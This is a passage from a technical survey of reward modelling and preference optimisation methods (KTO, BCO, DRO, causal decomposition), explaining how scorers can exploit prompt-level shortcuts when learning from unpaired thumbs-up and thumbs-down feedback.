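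The size of the prompt-free gap depends heavily on how the prompts are weighted. In principle, each prompt should count in proportion to the probability that it led to these two responses. Mao and colleagues can calculate this if they have the language model that wrote the responses. For other datasets, they give the real prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among randomly chosen prompts. If the goldfish prompt gets 90 percent of the weight, the prompt-free gap rises from 1.0 to 1.84, and at 100 percent it reaches the full 2.0. Exact probabilities would often put most of the weight on the real prompt too, because a goldfish poem is much more likely after a request for one than after a request for Python. The size of the prompt-free gap is therefore a poor measure of how much a scorer ignores prompts, though it can still help to rank training pairs.

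### Choosing pairs by their prompt-free gap

Mao and colleagues use the prompt-free gap to judge whether training on a pair may reinforce a shortcut. If the gap already strongly favours the preferred response, another update on the pair may only reinforce the shortcut. If the gap is small or negative, the shortcut doesn't help or favours the wrong response, as when people preferred the shorter response but the scorer gives longer responses higher scores.

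At each step, the method draws pairs, computes their prompt-free gaps with the current scorer, and trains only on pairs whose gaps fall below a threshold. It returns the other pairs to the dataset, where they can be drawn again a limited number of times. The method splits recent gaps into a low and a high cluster and sets the threshold to a moving average of the boundary between them.

They tested this first on two artificial datasets made from Reddit preferences. In one, the longer response won in 80 percent of pairs. For the other, they took a random half of the data and added a twin of each pair with the same two responses and the opposite label. The twin's prompt ended with an instruction to be as long or as short as possible, whichever justified the new label. This is the situation in which a scorer can't succeed without the prompt. They then trained larger models on 300,000 ordinary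 preference pairs. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench:

| Training data | Base model | All pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response wins 80% of pairs | Llama 3.2 1B | 50.6 | 55.8 |
| Pairs with reversed twins | Llama 3.2 1B | 46.4 | 51.6 |
| Ordinary preference data | Llama 3 8B | 72 | 82 |
| Ordinary preference data | Mistral 7B | 66 | 75 |

Training on the Reddit data without any twins gave 52.0, so selection almost undid the damage from the twins. But it did so largely by favouring the original pairs, which were harder to learn, so the result doesn't show that the scorer learned to follow the instructions about length.

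The gains on ordinary data are large and exceed those of *RRM* (2024), a method that adds responses from other prompts and reached 77 and 70 percent in the same comparison. Best-of-n selection also improved. With 32 candidates and a scorer trained on the Reddit data, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 35.8 to 44.7 percent. But the two responses in a RewardBench pair share a prompt, so a scorer can improve there by relying less on length without relying more on the prompt. Mao and colleagues also note that their split assumes the reward is the sum of the two parts, which may not hold for every reward model, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a score.

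### Recovering the prompt from the response

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the fact that responses reveal their prompts as a training signal. If a response does what the user asked, the request should be possible to reconstruct from the response.

The dataset contains 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different language models. A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents text with a few active features from a long list, reduced each response to its 192 strongest features. A linear decoder then learned to predict the prompt's embedding from those features. Its squared error, $s(x,y)$, is low when the response closely reflects the prompt.

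On 300 test examples, the decoder gave good responses a lower error than longer or more flattering rewrites 87.7 percent of the time. A decoder trained on 80,000 prompts with one response each did so 83.3 percent of the time, so seeing several responses to the same prompt helped. But the first decoder did no better than guessing, at 48.7 percent, when comparing responses that people preferred with those they rejected. Its error measures whether a response reflects the request, which is only part of what makes a response good, so a wrong answer on the right subject can still have a low error.

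The error therefore supplements the preference labels. For a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) + k\big[s(x,y_c) - s(x,y_r)\big]\Big)$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the extra term. Suppose the scorer currently rates both responses equally. Ordinary training would push their scores apart with strength 0.5. If the preferred response reflects the prompt better and the extra term is −1, the push rises to 0.73. If the rejected response reflects it better and the term is +1, the push falls to 0.27. With enough data, the result is the ordinary score minus $k$ times the decoder's error, so the scorer learns to deduct points for losing sight of the request.

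Lu and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough prompts and responses, shortcut features average out and the decoder comes close to an ideal one that depends only on the user's intent. They assume that the embedding of a response is the sum of a part determined by intent and a part determined by shortcut features such as wordiness. The shortcut part must be independent of the prompt, average out to zero, and rarely take extreme values. The features that express intent must also stand out clearly enough that the shortcut part seldom changes which of them the autoencoder keeps. The remaining assumptions limit the size and spread of the embeddings.

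Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. People who ask for an essay get longer answers than people who ask for a capital city, so a decoder could use length to infer something about the prompt. Lu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the error and length in their data, which is reassuring, but only for length. The bound on a new prediction also contains a term for the variation in a single response, which more training data doesn't shrink.

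With a 9-billion-parameter base model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22 to 86.83 percent. Most of the gain came from reasoning (82.9 to 89.9 percent) and the harder chat questions (63.4 to 68.9 percent). A 2-billion-parameter model improved from 72.46 to 74.54 percent.

A test with rewritten responses gives more direct evidence of whether the scorer uses the prompt. Lu and colleagues made a short and a long version of the same good response, plus a long version that drifted slightly off topic. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter scorer ranked the short version above the on-topic long one only 24.6 percent of the time, and it did no better than chance at ranking the on-topic long version above the off-topic one. With the extra term, the scorer ranked the short version higher 48.0 percent of the time, which is close to chance, and the on-topic long version above the off-topic one 64.2 percent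 of the time.

Relying more on the prompt can make a reward model less accurate when the right response is a refusal, because a good refusal may reflect the request much less than a harmful answer does. Lu and colleagues so switch off the extra term when the preferred response has a much larger error than the rejected one, which affects about 7 percent of the training pairs. Even so, the larger model's accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7 to 88.2 percent.

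## How do KTO and similar objectives learn from single labelled answers?

When a user gives a thumbs-up to a goldfish poem, there is only one response to score, but the Bradley-Terry loss needs the difference between two scores. Methods for single labelled responses instead compare the score with a *reference point*, a number that the score should exceed if the response was good and fall below if it was bad. The methods differ mainly in how they choose that number, and this choice determines what happens to the prompt effect.

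### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

KTO, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the policy directly, as DPO does. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. According to their prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. They become less sensitive to further changes as the gain or loss grows, and they feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size.

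The method starts with DPO's implicit reward $\hat r(x,y)$, which is $\beta$ times a log-ratio of probabilities. The reference point is the average of that log-ratio over the policy's own responses to the prompt:

$$z_0 = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}\right]$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. A *value function* then converts the distance between the implicit reward and the reference point into a number:

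$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y) - \beta z_0\big) & \text{if the response is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta z_0 - \hat r(x,y)\big) & \text{if it is bad} \end{cases}$$

The loss is $\lambda_D - v$ for a good response and $\lambda_U - v$ for a bad one. Suppose a poem has an implicit reward of 1.0, $\beta z_0$ is 0.2 and both weights are 1. If the user liked the poem, its value $v$ is $\sigma(0.8)$, or 0.69, and the loss is 0.31. If the user disliked it, $v$ is $\sigma(-0.8)$, or 0.31, and the loss is 0.69.

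The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that training usually worked best when the good examples had between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With ten bad examples for each good one and $\lambda_U$ set to 1, $\lambda_D$ would be 10 to 15. They suggest giving the bad examples more weight when avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxic output.

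Each update raises the probability of a good response or lowers that of a bad one. Writing $m$ for $\hat r - \beta z_0$, the strength of the push is proportional to

$$\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(m)\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight for that kind of example. The product $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$ peaks at 0.25, when the implicit reward equals the reference point, and falls to 0.018 when the two are 4 apart in either direction. KTO therefore learns little from a response that is already far on the right side, but also little from one that is far on the wrong side. In DPO, the corresponding factor for a pair with a gap of 4 in the wrong direction is 0.98, close to its maximum.

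Calculating $z_0$ exactly would require new samples from the policy at every step, which is slow. In practice, KTO shifts the responses in a small batch by one place, which pairs each prompt with another prompt's response. It averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, replaces a negative average with zero, and uses the result for every example in the batch. The original pairs would give a less typical average, because people often chose those responses as especially good or bad examples.

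The mismatched responses have no labels, and training treats $z_0$ as a constant, so it doesn't push their probabilities up or down. They therefore don't serve as negative examples, but they do affect how strongly each labelled example counts. When Ethayarajh and colleagues fixed $z_0$ at zero, accuracy fell by 4.0 points on a test of school mathematics and by 3.6 points on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

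Because the whole batch shares one estimate, KTO compares a poem and a code function to the same reference point, even if users like almost every function and hardly any poems. The estimate therefore can't remove the prompt effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that adding a term that depends only on the prompt to a reward changes its KTO values if the reference point stays fixed, even though the term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

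### One response per prompt

Most of the KTO experiments split existing same-prompt pairs into separate good and bad examples, so KTO might have benefited from seeing both responses to the same prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this by keeping only one response to each prompt. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the OpenAssistant preference dataset and a related model, Zephyr, on the UltraFeedback dataset. The restriction removed 72 percent of the OpenAssistant data and half of UltraFeedback.

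| Method | OpenAssistant: win rate (%) | UltraFeedback: school mathematics (%) | UltraFeedback: hard reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 60.0 | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, all responses | 65.2 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 63.1 | 50.0 | 49.9 |

The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to one from the dataset. Its 90 percent confidence intervals extend almost 4 points either way, so the OpenAssistant result shows only that KTO with one response per prompt was about as good as DPO. KTO's advantage in mathematics is much larger. On a test of general knowledge, all three methods scored about 58 percent.

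In another experiment, the team discarded 90 percent of the good examples and kept all the bad ones, which left most of the bad ones unpaired. KTO still outperformed DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

These results show that KTO doesn't need two responses to the same prompt. But the good and bad examples came from datasets in which each prompt had both a good and a bad response. If we keep one response per prompt at random, a prompt about goldfish is as likely to keep its good response as a prompt about Python, so the prompt doesn't help to predict the label. In thumbs-up data it may help, because some kinds of prompt may get a higher share of good labels than others.

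### Noisy and contradictory labels

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer two explanations for KTO's results in these tests, where it received less information than DPO. The first is that KTO's gradient is small when the implicit reward is far from the reference point. If a user presses thumbs-down by mistake under an excellent poem, the implicit reward may be far above that point, and KTO will largely ignore the label. However, it will also ignore a correct label that is hard to learn. The researchers suggest a smaller $\beta$ and more passes through the data to reduce this risk, and expect DPO to work better when preferences are consistent and have little noise.

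The second explanation concerns contradictory preferences. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer the first of two poems and 40 percent prefer the second. DPO's best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the first factor on the right is about 58. If the reference model was more than 58 times as likely to write the second poem as the first, the trained policy will still write the second more often, even though the majority prefers the first. In this two-response case, KTO with equal weights always pushes the policy towards the majority's choice, though the push weakens as training continues.

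KTO's behaviour is not clearly better. DPO balances a narrow majority against the penalty for moving away from the reference model, as its objective specifies, while KTO gradually eliminates the answer that 40 percent of people preferred. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority in this way conflicts with many theories of fairness.

### Binary cross-entropy and the DPO loss

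Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, give a different account of why single labels work. Their method, BCO, treats the implicit reward as the output of an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response is good. Let $a$ be the implicit reward of a good response and $b$ that of a bad one. The usual classification loss, binary cross-entropy, is always higher than the DPO loss for the same two responses:

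$$-\log\sigma(a-b) \;<\; -\log\sigma(a) - \log\sigma(-b)$$

To prove this, note that $-\log\sigma(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$. The right-hand side is then

$$\log\big[(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{b})\big] = \log\big[1 + e^{-(a-b)} + e^{-a} + e^{b}\big]$$

while the left-hand side is $\log[1+e^{-(a-b)}]$. The two extra terms, $e^{-a}$ and $e^{b}$, are positive, which completes the proof. If $a$ is 1.0 and $b$ is −0.5, the DPO loss is 0.20 and the cross-entropy is 0.79.

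The right-hand side has one term for each response, so its average over a dataset is the average for the good responses plus the average for the bad ones. We can estimate these two averages from separate examples, so the method doesn't need pairs. But their sum bounds the DPO loss only if both averages are taken over the same distribution of prompts.

The inequality holds for any two numbers, so it still applies when the good and bad responses answer different prompts. If the good response is a poem about a goldfish and the bad one is a Python function, the cross-entropy bounds the loss on a comparison across prompts. The prompt effect does not cancel in that comparison, so reducing the bound may teach the model to separate goldfish prompts from Python prompts. Jung and colleagues propose reweighting the examples when the prompts differ, which the next section examines.

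Even when the prompts match, cross-entropy depends on the overall level of the rewards. Adding 10 to both rewards in the example leaves the DPO loss at 0.20 but raises the cross-entropy to 9.50, almost all of it from the bad response. Jung and colleagues therefore subtract a constant $\delta$ from every reward before calculating the cross-entropy. This *reward shift* doesn't change the gap $a-b$, so the bound still holds. The extra terms become $e^{-(a-\delta)} + e^{b-\delta}$, and their sum is smallest when $\delta$ is halfway between $a$ and $b$. With rewards of 11.0 and 9.5, a shift of 10.25 reduces the cross-entropy to 0.77.

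A single labelled response has no paired response from which to calculate a midpoint, so BCO uses one $\delta$ for all of them. It sets $\delta$ halfway between the average implicit reward of the good examples and that of the bad ones, smoothed with a moving average. This corrects the overall reward level but not the level of each prompt.

A bound can also have its minimum in a different place from the loss it bounds. With $\delta$ at the midpoint of a pair, the cross-entropy equals $-2\log\sigma\big((a-b)/2\big)$. This is the loss from Section 2 that doubles the estimated effects when an analyst fits a baseline to each matched pair. If 82 percent of people prefer the first poem, the DPO loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.5 and the cross-entropy with this shift is lowest at about 3.0, though the order of the two poems is correct in both cases.

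Jung and colleagues tested the shift on two preference datasets in which every prompt had a good and a bad response. Plain cross-entropy did worse than DPO, but adding the shift brought it to about DPO's level. On one dataset, Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless conversations, KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO did. KTO's advantage over DPO in its original tests therefore does not hold on every dataset.

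### Reward models as classifiers

The same idea works for a separate scorer. Sun and colleagues split each comparison into two examples, a winner and a loser, and train a classifier to predict which label a prompt-response item received. The classifier's *logit*, the logarithm of its predicted odds of winning, serves as the reward. Because the training examples are independent, any standard classifier works, including decision trees, which don't fit easily into the Bradley-Terry setup.

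The classifier predicts an item's *marginal* chance of winning, which is its chance averaged over the opponents it might face. If item $i$ has the Bradley-Terry score $r_i$ and its opponents have scores $r_j$, Sun and colleagues prove that

$$\text{logit}\,P(i \text{ wins}) \;\geq\; r_i - \log \mathbb{E}_j\big[e^{r_j}\big]$$

The last term is constant if all items are compared with the same range of opponents. But in same-prompt pairs, a response's opponents are other responses to the same prompt, so the term varies between prompts.

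In the pool from Section 2, the two goldfish poems scored 4.0 and 2.0, and the two functions scored 5.5 and 4.5. If annotators compare responses only within a prompt, the first poem wins 88 percent of the time, so its logit is 2.0 and the second poem's is −2.0. The first function wins 73 percent of the time, so its logit is only 1.0. The classifier orders the responses correctly within each prompt, but it puts the first poem above the first function, which has a higher score, because the poem was compared with a weaker response.

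Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, and this is enough for best-of-n. Their classifier's loss never subtracts one score from another, but each same-prompt comparison in their data contributes one winner and one loser. The prompt alone therefore does not predict the label, which keeps the classifier from learning which prompts are popular.

In their experiments, an existing reward model supplied the labels, with added noise, and each trained scorer picked the response it rated highest out of 500. They tested three language models, each with and without fine-tuning, on questions about helpfulness and harmlessness. The classifiers generally picked better responses than the Bradley-Terry models, except when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong. Their performance also fell less as the share of wrong labels rose towards 38 percent.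 The simulated labelling errors occurred mainly on responses of similar quality, so the results may not carry over to people who share a systematic bias.

### A learned baseline for each prompt

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, address the prompt effect directly. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), trains a second network, $V(x)$, which sees only the prompt. For a response with a numerical label $r$, such as 1 for thumbs-up and 0 for thumbs-down, the loss is

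$$\frac{1}{2}\left(r - V(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2$$

The policy therefore only has to fit the part of the label that $V(x)$ does not account for. Suppose the reference model writes one of two poems with equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The best $V(x)$ is 0.62, which leaves log-ratios of +0.38 and −0.62, so the policy writes the first poem 73 percent of the time. If both rewards rise by 10, $V(x)$ becomes 10.62 and the policy stays the same.

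Richemond and colleagues prove that this solution is unique if the data cover every response the reference model could give. When the loss is zero, the policy must be $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{(r - V(x))/\beta}$. Because its probabilities must sum to 1, only one value of $V(x)$ is possible for each prompt.

Real feedback has far less coverage than that. If each prompt has only one labelled response, $V(x)$ could memorise the labels and reach a loss of zero without changing the policy. DRO works on such data only if $V$ generalises, so that it learns how much users tend to like answers to requests for goldfish poems, while the policy learns the differences between poems.

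In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers can subtract any prompt-only baseline from the reward without changing the average update, because the policy wrote the responses. When the responses were logged from another model, the baseline changes the average update, so a wrong baseline leads to a wrong policy. Richemond and colleagues therefore criticise KTO for using one baseline for the whole batch. In their framework, a single constant gives the best policy only if the right $V(x)$ is the same for every prompt. DRO did significantly better than KTO on UltraFeedback with T5 language models of up to 3 billion parameters, although these models are small and use an older design than those in the KTO tests.

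### Why a policy can't raise the score of a whole prompt

A separate scorer can add 10 to every response under a prompt, but an implicit reward cannot. To see why, average $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}\right] = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = 1$$

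This assumes that the reference model gives every possible response a nonzero probability, as language models normally do. The average is 1 for every prompt, however popular. If the implicit rewards of some responses rise above zero, others must fall below it.

Suppose the reference model writes the first goldfish poem with probability 0.2, the second with probability 0.1, and something else the rest of the time. Users like both poems, and training doubles both probabilities. Each poem's log-ratio is now +0.69, but the total probability of other responses has fallen from 0.7 to 0.4. Users never rated those responses, and some may be better than either poem.

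The constraint hardly limits the implicit reward of any one long answer. A reference model might give such an answer a probability of $e^{-100}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the answer's implicit reward could rise to almost 10 before its probability reached 1. A policy can therefore give high implicit rewards to all the labelled answers to a popular prompt, though not to every possible answer.

Popular prompts therefore affect a policy differently from a scorer. Suppose users like 90 percent of the answers to Python prompts and 50 percent of the poems, regardless of quality. A scorer trained as a classifier can predict these labels as well as possible by giving every Python answer a logit of 2.2 and every poem 0, without preferring any answer over another to the same prompt. A policy with one shared reference point has no separate constant for Python prompts, so it can fit the labels only by making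 the logged Python answers more likely than unlogged ones, even when the logged ones are no better. DRO avoids this if $V(x)$ learns the two rates.

Pairwise training can also move probability to responses that nobody labelled. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that the DPO loss does not penalise changes in the total probability of the two responses. In the goldfish example, the first poem could fall from 0.2 to 0.1 and the second from 0.1 to 0.01. The DPO loss would be lower, because the preferred poem would be ten times as likely as the other instead of twice. But the total probability of all other responses would rise from 0.7 to 0.89. The paper proposes keeping the pair's total probability constant, so that the preferred poem gains only what the other loses.

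### Use in 2025 and 2026

KTO is still a standard method for data without pairs. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it for programming, using feedback from running the code. *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment* (2026) recommends KTO when bad examples are noisy, rare or only partly paired.

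Comparisons between KTO and DPO are sensitive to training settings. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a learning rate for KTO that is 2 to 10 times DPO's, because KTO's rewards tend to be smaller. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), a study of what models learn from preference pairs, uses the same learning rate for both methods but sets $\beta$ to 0.5 for KTO and 0.2 for DPO.

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) changes the reference point. It applies KTO to language models that refine a whole text in parallel instead of writing it word by word. Even estimating the probability of a response takes a lot of computation for these models, so the method replaces the mismatched pairs with the average score of the labelled examples in the batch. The paper proves that this choice minimises the random error in the centred scores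 among reference points shared by the whole batch. An automatic judge preferred the trained model to the original 65.9 percent of the time on one dataset and 62.3 percent on another. This comparison shows that KTO improved the model, but not how it compares with training on pairs.

Language models can also supply the labels, but they are less reliable when they see only one response. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked 12 judge models to rate each response ten times. Even the most consistent judges gave a response their most common rating for it only 70 to 80 percent of the time. Ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rated the preferred response higher in 50.1 percent of pairs and rated both responses the same in another 42.5 percent. A developer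 who turned such ratings into good and bad labels would often give both responses in a pair the same label.

In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested KTO and BCO on data with doubtful negative labels. To teach a model one person's writing style, they labelled that person's texts as good and other people's as bad. On all five writing tasks, both methods matched the person's actual words less well than simply training on that person's texts, though BCO came closer than KTO. Other people's texts share grammar, subject knowledge and common stylistic habits with the target person's, so labelling them as bad penalises these shared features too.

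The remedy estimates how much the two groups of texts have in common and reduces the penalty accordingly. It calculates the reduction from the loss that the target person's own texts would have if they were labelled bad. With this correction, the model outperformed KTO and BCO on every task and also beat ordinary training on the person's texts.

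## What can a scorer exploit when liked and disliked answers come from different prompts?

In most of the tests in Section 4, the prompt did not help predict the label, because each prompt either had both a good and a bad response or kept one of the two with equal probability. Feedback from a working chatbot is rarely so balanced. Suppose half of the prompts ask for help with writing and half ask for code, and users like 80 percent of the writing answers and 30 percent of the code answers. To isolate the problem, suppose also that within each group, users like good and bad answers at the same rate.

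A scorer that uses only the topic can predict "liked" for writing and "disliked" for code. If each topic makes up half of the data, and the scorer is right on 80 percent of the writing answers and 70 percent of the code answers, its overall accuracy is 75 percent. Its cross-entropy loss is 0.56, compared with 0.69 for the best constant guess. But because it gives every answer to a prompt the same score, its within-prompt accuracy is 50 percent, no better than chance.

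The AUC, another common measure, hides the failure just as much. It is the probability that a randomly chosen liked answer scores higher than a randomly chosen disliked one, with ties counting as half. Most such pairs come from different prompts, and here scoring by topic alone gives an AUC of 0.75.

In real data, the label depends on the answer as well as the topic. An ideal classifier would learn both effects, and the topic would then do no harm in best-of-n, because it adds the same amount to every candidate's score. But the scorer may attribute the topic's effect to a feature of the response. Suppose every answer to a coding prompt contains a block of code, and no answer to a writing prompt does. The log-odds of a like are 1.4 for writing and −0.8 for code, a drop of 2.2. A linear scorer can fit that drop with a weight on "the prompt is about code", a weight on "the response contains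 code", or any mixture of the two. A mild penalty on the squares of the weights splits the drop about equally, so containing code lowers a response's score by 1.1 points under any prompt. If a user then asks for a Python function and one of the four candidates is an apology with no code, the apology gets a 1.1-point advantage over the candidates that contain code. In same-prompt pairs where both responses contain code, that feature cancels, so the comparison contributes no gradient to its weight.

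Labels that depend on the prompt are a bigger problem than unpaired responses. Han and colleagues measured the effect of unpaired responses using Anthropic's dataset of helpful conversations. They kept one response from each pair at random and labeled it 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if they had not. A classifier trained on these single labels was about 3 percent less accurate at ordering held-out pairs than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full pairs, and the difference became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. Because the responses were chosen at random, the prompt did not predict the label, as in the KTO tests with one response per prompt.

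### What a prompt can give away

Users' reactions may depend on what they want from the chatbot, which a prompt can reveal. As noted in Section 1, hearts on Meta's chatbot cluster in certain kinds of conversation, so a scorer can learn to recognise those conversations instead of good answers. Reactions may also depend on the user's mood, because someone already angry may dislike whatever the chatbot writes next.

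A question's difficulty or language can also predict the label. If a chatbot often fails at hard proofs, a scorer can predict many dislikes from the question alone. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes role-playing social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that sometimes answered Hindi messages in English. A scorer trained on complaints about this might give low scores to all Hindi conversations, rather than only to English replies to Hindi messages.

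The prompt can also indicate how likely users are to leave feedback at all. People often copy a useful factual answer into a document but rarely copy a line of friendly conversation, however much they enjoyed it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* treats a copy as requiring both that the user is satisfied and that they act on that satisfaction. Suppose users are satisfied with 60 percent of answers of both kinds, but satisfied users copy half of the factual answers and only 5 percent of the conversational ones. The copy rates are then 30 percent and 3 percent, a tenfold difference even though users are equally satisfied with both kinds.

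The paper's remedy trains two predictors together, one for satisfaction, $s$, and one for the tendency to act, $t$. An answer that nobody copied counts as partly satisfactory, with the weight

$$P(\text{satisfied} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{s(1-t)}{1-st}$$

In the example, this weight is 0.43 for an uncopied factual answer and 0.59 for an uncopied conversational one, so the lack of a copy counts less against the factual answer, which people seldom copy anyway. The paper proves that the resulting loss is unbiased if the weights are correct. However, the copying records show only the product $st$. A copy rate of 3 percent could mean 60 percent satisfaction and 5 percent action, or 5 percent satisfaction and 60 percent action, and telling these apart requires other information. The paper's experiments simulate feedback, setting its probability for each example according to the true label,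 so they do not directly test whether the method can handle differences between topics.

### Liked answers from one task, disliked answers from another

Jung and colleagues tested the prompt shortcut in a controlled experiment, using ShareGPT and FLAN prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. ShareGPT is a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT, and FLAN is a collection of standard language tasks rewritten as instructions. The researchers kept only the preferred response for most of the ShareGPT prompts and only the rejected response for most of the FLAN prompts. They kept both responses for the rest, and varied the share of training examples that came from these overlapping prompts while holding the total number of examples fixed.

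With an overlap of 25 percent, 87.5 percent of the ShareGPT examples and 12.5 percent of the FLAN examples are liked. A scorer that only recognises the task would be right 87.5 percent of the time. With an overlap of 100 percent, each task has as many likes as dislikes, so the same scorer would be right half the time.

The team started from a 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM model already trained to follow instructions. They trained it with KTO, with BCO, and with a version of BCO without the reweighting described below. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those of a Llama 2 chat model on 300 prompts from each task. At 25 percent overlap, KTO and unweighted BCO both did worse than the starting model on the FLAN tasks. BCO with reweighting did better than the starting model at every overlap they tried.

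The drop probably happens because a policy cannot give a whole prompt a low score (Section 4). When nearly all the FLAN examples are disliked, the policy can fit those labels only by making the logged answers less likely. This also suppresses whatever those answers share with good ones, such as the short, direct format that many of these tasks need.

On the ShareGPT tasks, reweighting helped most when the overlap was high, which is harder to explain than the rest of the result. As the overlap rises, the liked and disliked prompts become more alike and the correct weights approach 1, so reweighting should have helped less.

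### Reweighting the dislikes

BCO's loss bounds the DPO loss only if the liked and disliked examples have the same distribution of prompts. Jung and colleagues restore this condition by giving each disliked example a weight. Write $p^+(x)$ for the distribution of prompts among liked examples and $p^-(x)$ for the distribution among disliked ones. Multiplying the loss on each disliked example by $p^+(x)/p^-(x)$ makes the disliked prompts count as if they came from $p^+$. By Bayes' rule,

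$$\frac{p^+(x)}{p^-(x)} = \frac{P(\text{liked} \mid x)}{P(\text{disliked} \mid x)} \cdot \frac{P(\text{disliked})}{P(\text{liked})}$$

The second factor is the same for every prompt, and it equals 1 if there are as many likes as dislikes, which the derivation assumes. The weight is then simply the odds that a prompt's answer is liked. A small classifier that sees only the prompt can estimate these odds. Here is the calculation for 1,000 answers from the example that opened this section:

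| Topic | Liked | Disliked | Weight of each dislike | Weighted dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 400 | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Code | 150 | 350 | 0.43 | 150 |

After weighting, likes and dislikes balance within each topic, so a scorer that uses only the topic cannot get its loss below 0.69, the loss from guessing.

The weights also change what a classifier learns when the answers do matter. Dividing the odds of a like for one answer by the odds for its prompt is the same as subtracting log-odds, so with enough data the trained score becomes

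$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{liked} \mid x,y) - \text{logit}\,P(\text{liked} \mid x)$$

Suppose users like one poem 90 percent of the time and one function 50 percent of the time. Their log-odds are 2.2 and 0, so the poem looks far better. After subtracting the topic's log-odds, the poem scores 0.81 and the function 0.85, because each is better than usual for its topic by about the same amount. The subtraction doesn't change the order of answers to the same prompt. The method therefore serves much the same purpose as the learned baseline $V(x)$ of Richemond and colleagues, but it reweights the examples instead of fitting a second network alongside the policy.

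To test the method on less artificial data, Jung and colleagues split UltraFeedback by which language model wrote the answers and counted an answer as liked only if it earned a top helpfulness score. Liked and disliked answers still came from different mixes of prompts, because GPT-3.5's answers to FLAN and question-answering prompts earned top scores much less often than its answers to conversational ones. Reweighting improved BCO for both base models and all three sources of answers. KTO did not improve the StableLM model on two of the three sources.

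For the GPT-3.5 data, they also measured how much each part of BCO contributes. The table shows how often the trained StableLM model's answer beat GPT-3.5's:

| Training method | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 12.18 |
| With the reward shift | 13.75 |
| With reweighting | 14.84 |
| With both (BCO) | 16.16 |

Using both techniques together gains 4.0 points, close to the sum of their separate gains of 1.6 and 2.7. The combined gain depends heavily on the classifier that estimates the odds. BCO averages eight logistic regressions trained on different parts of the data. With only one regression, the win rate was 14.60 percent, less than a point above the win rate with the reward shift alone.

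An alternative scheme weights examples by how uncertain the label is given the prompt, so prompts with a predictable label count for less. The derivation does not justify these weights, but they also beat KTO and unweighted BCO. Reducing the influence of predictable prompts may therefore matter more than getting the exact ratio right.

The method assumes that liked and disliked data differ only in which prompts they contain, so that for a given prompt, the answers in both come from the same distribution. The assumption fails if, for example, most of the likes date from a new version of the chatbot and most of the dislikes from an old one. Even with matched prompts, a scorer could then predict the label from the difference in style between the versions.

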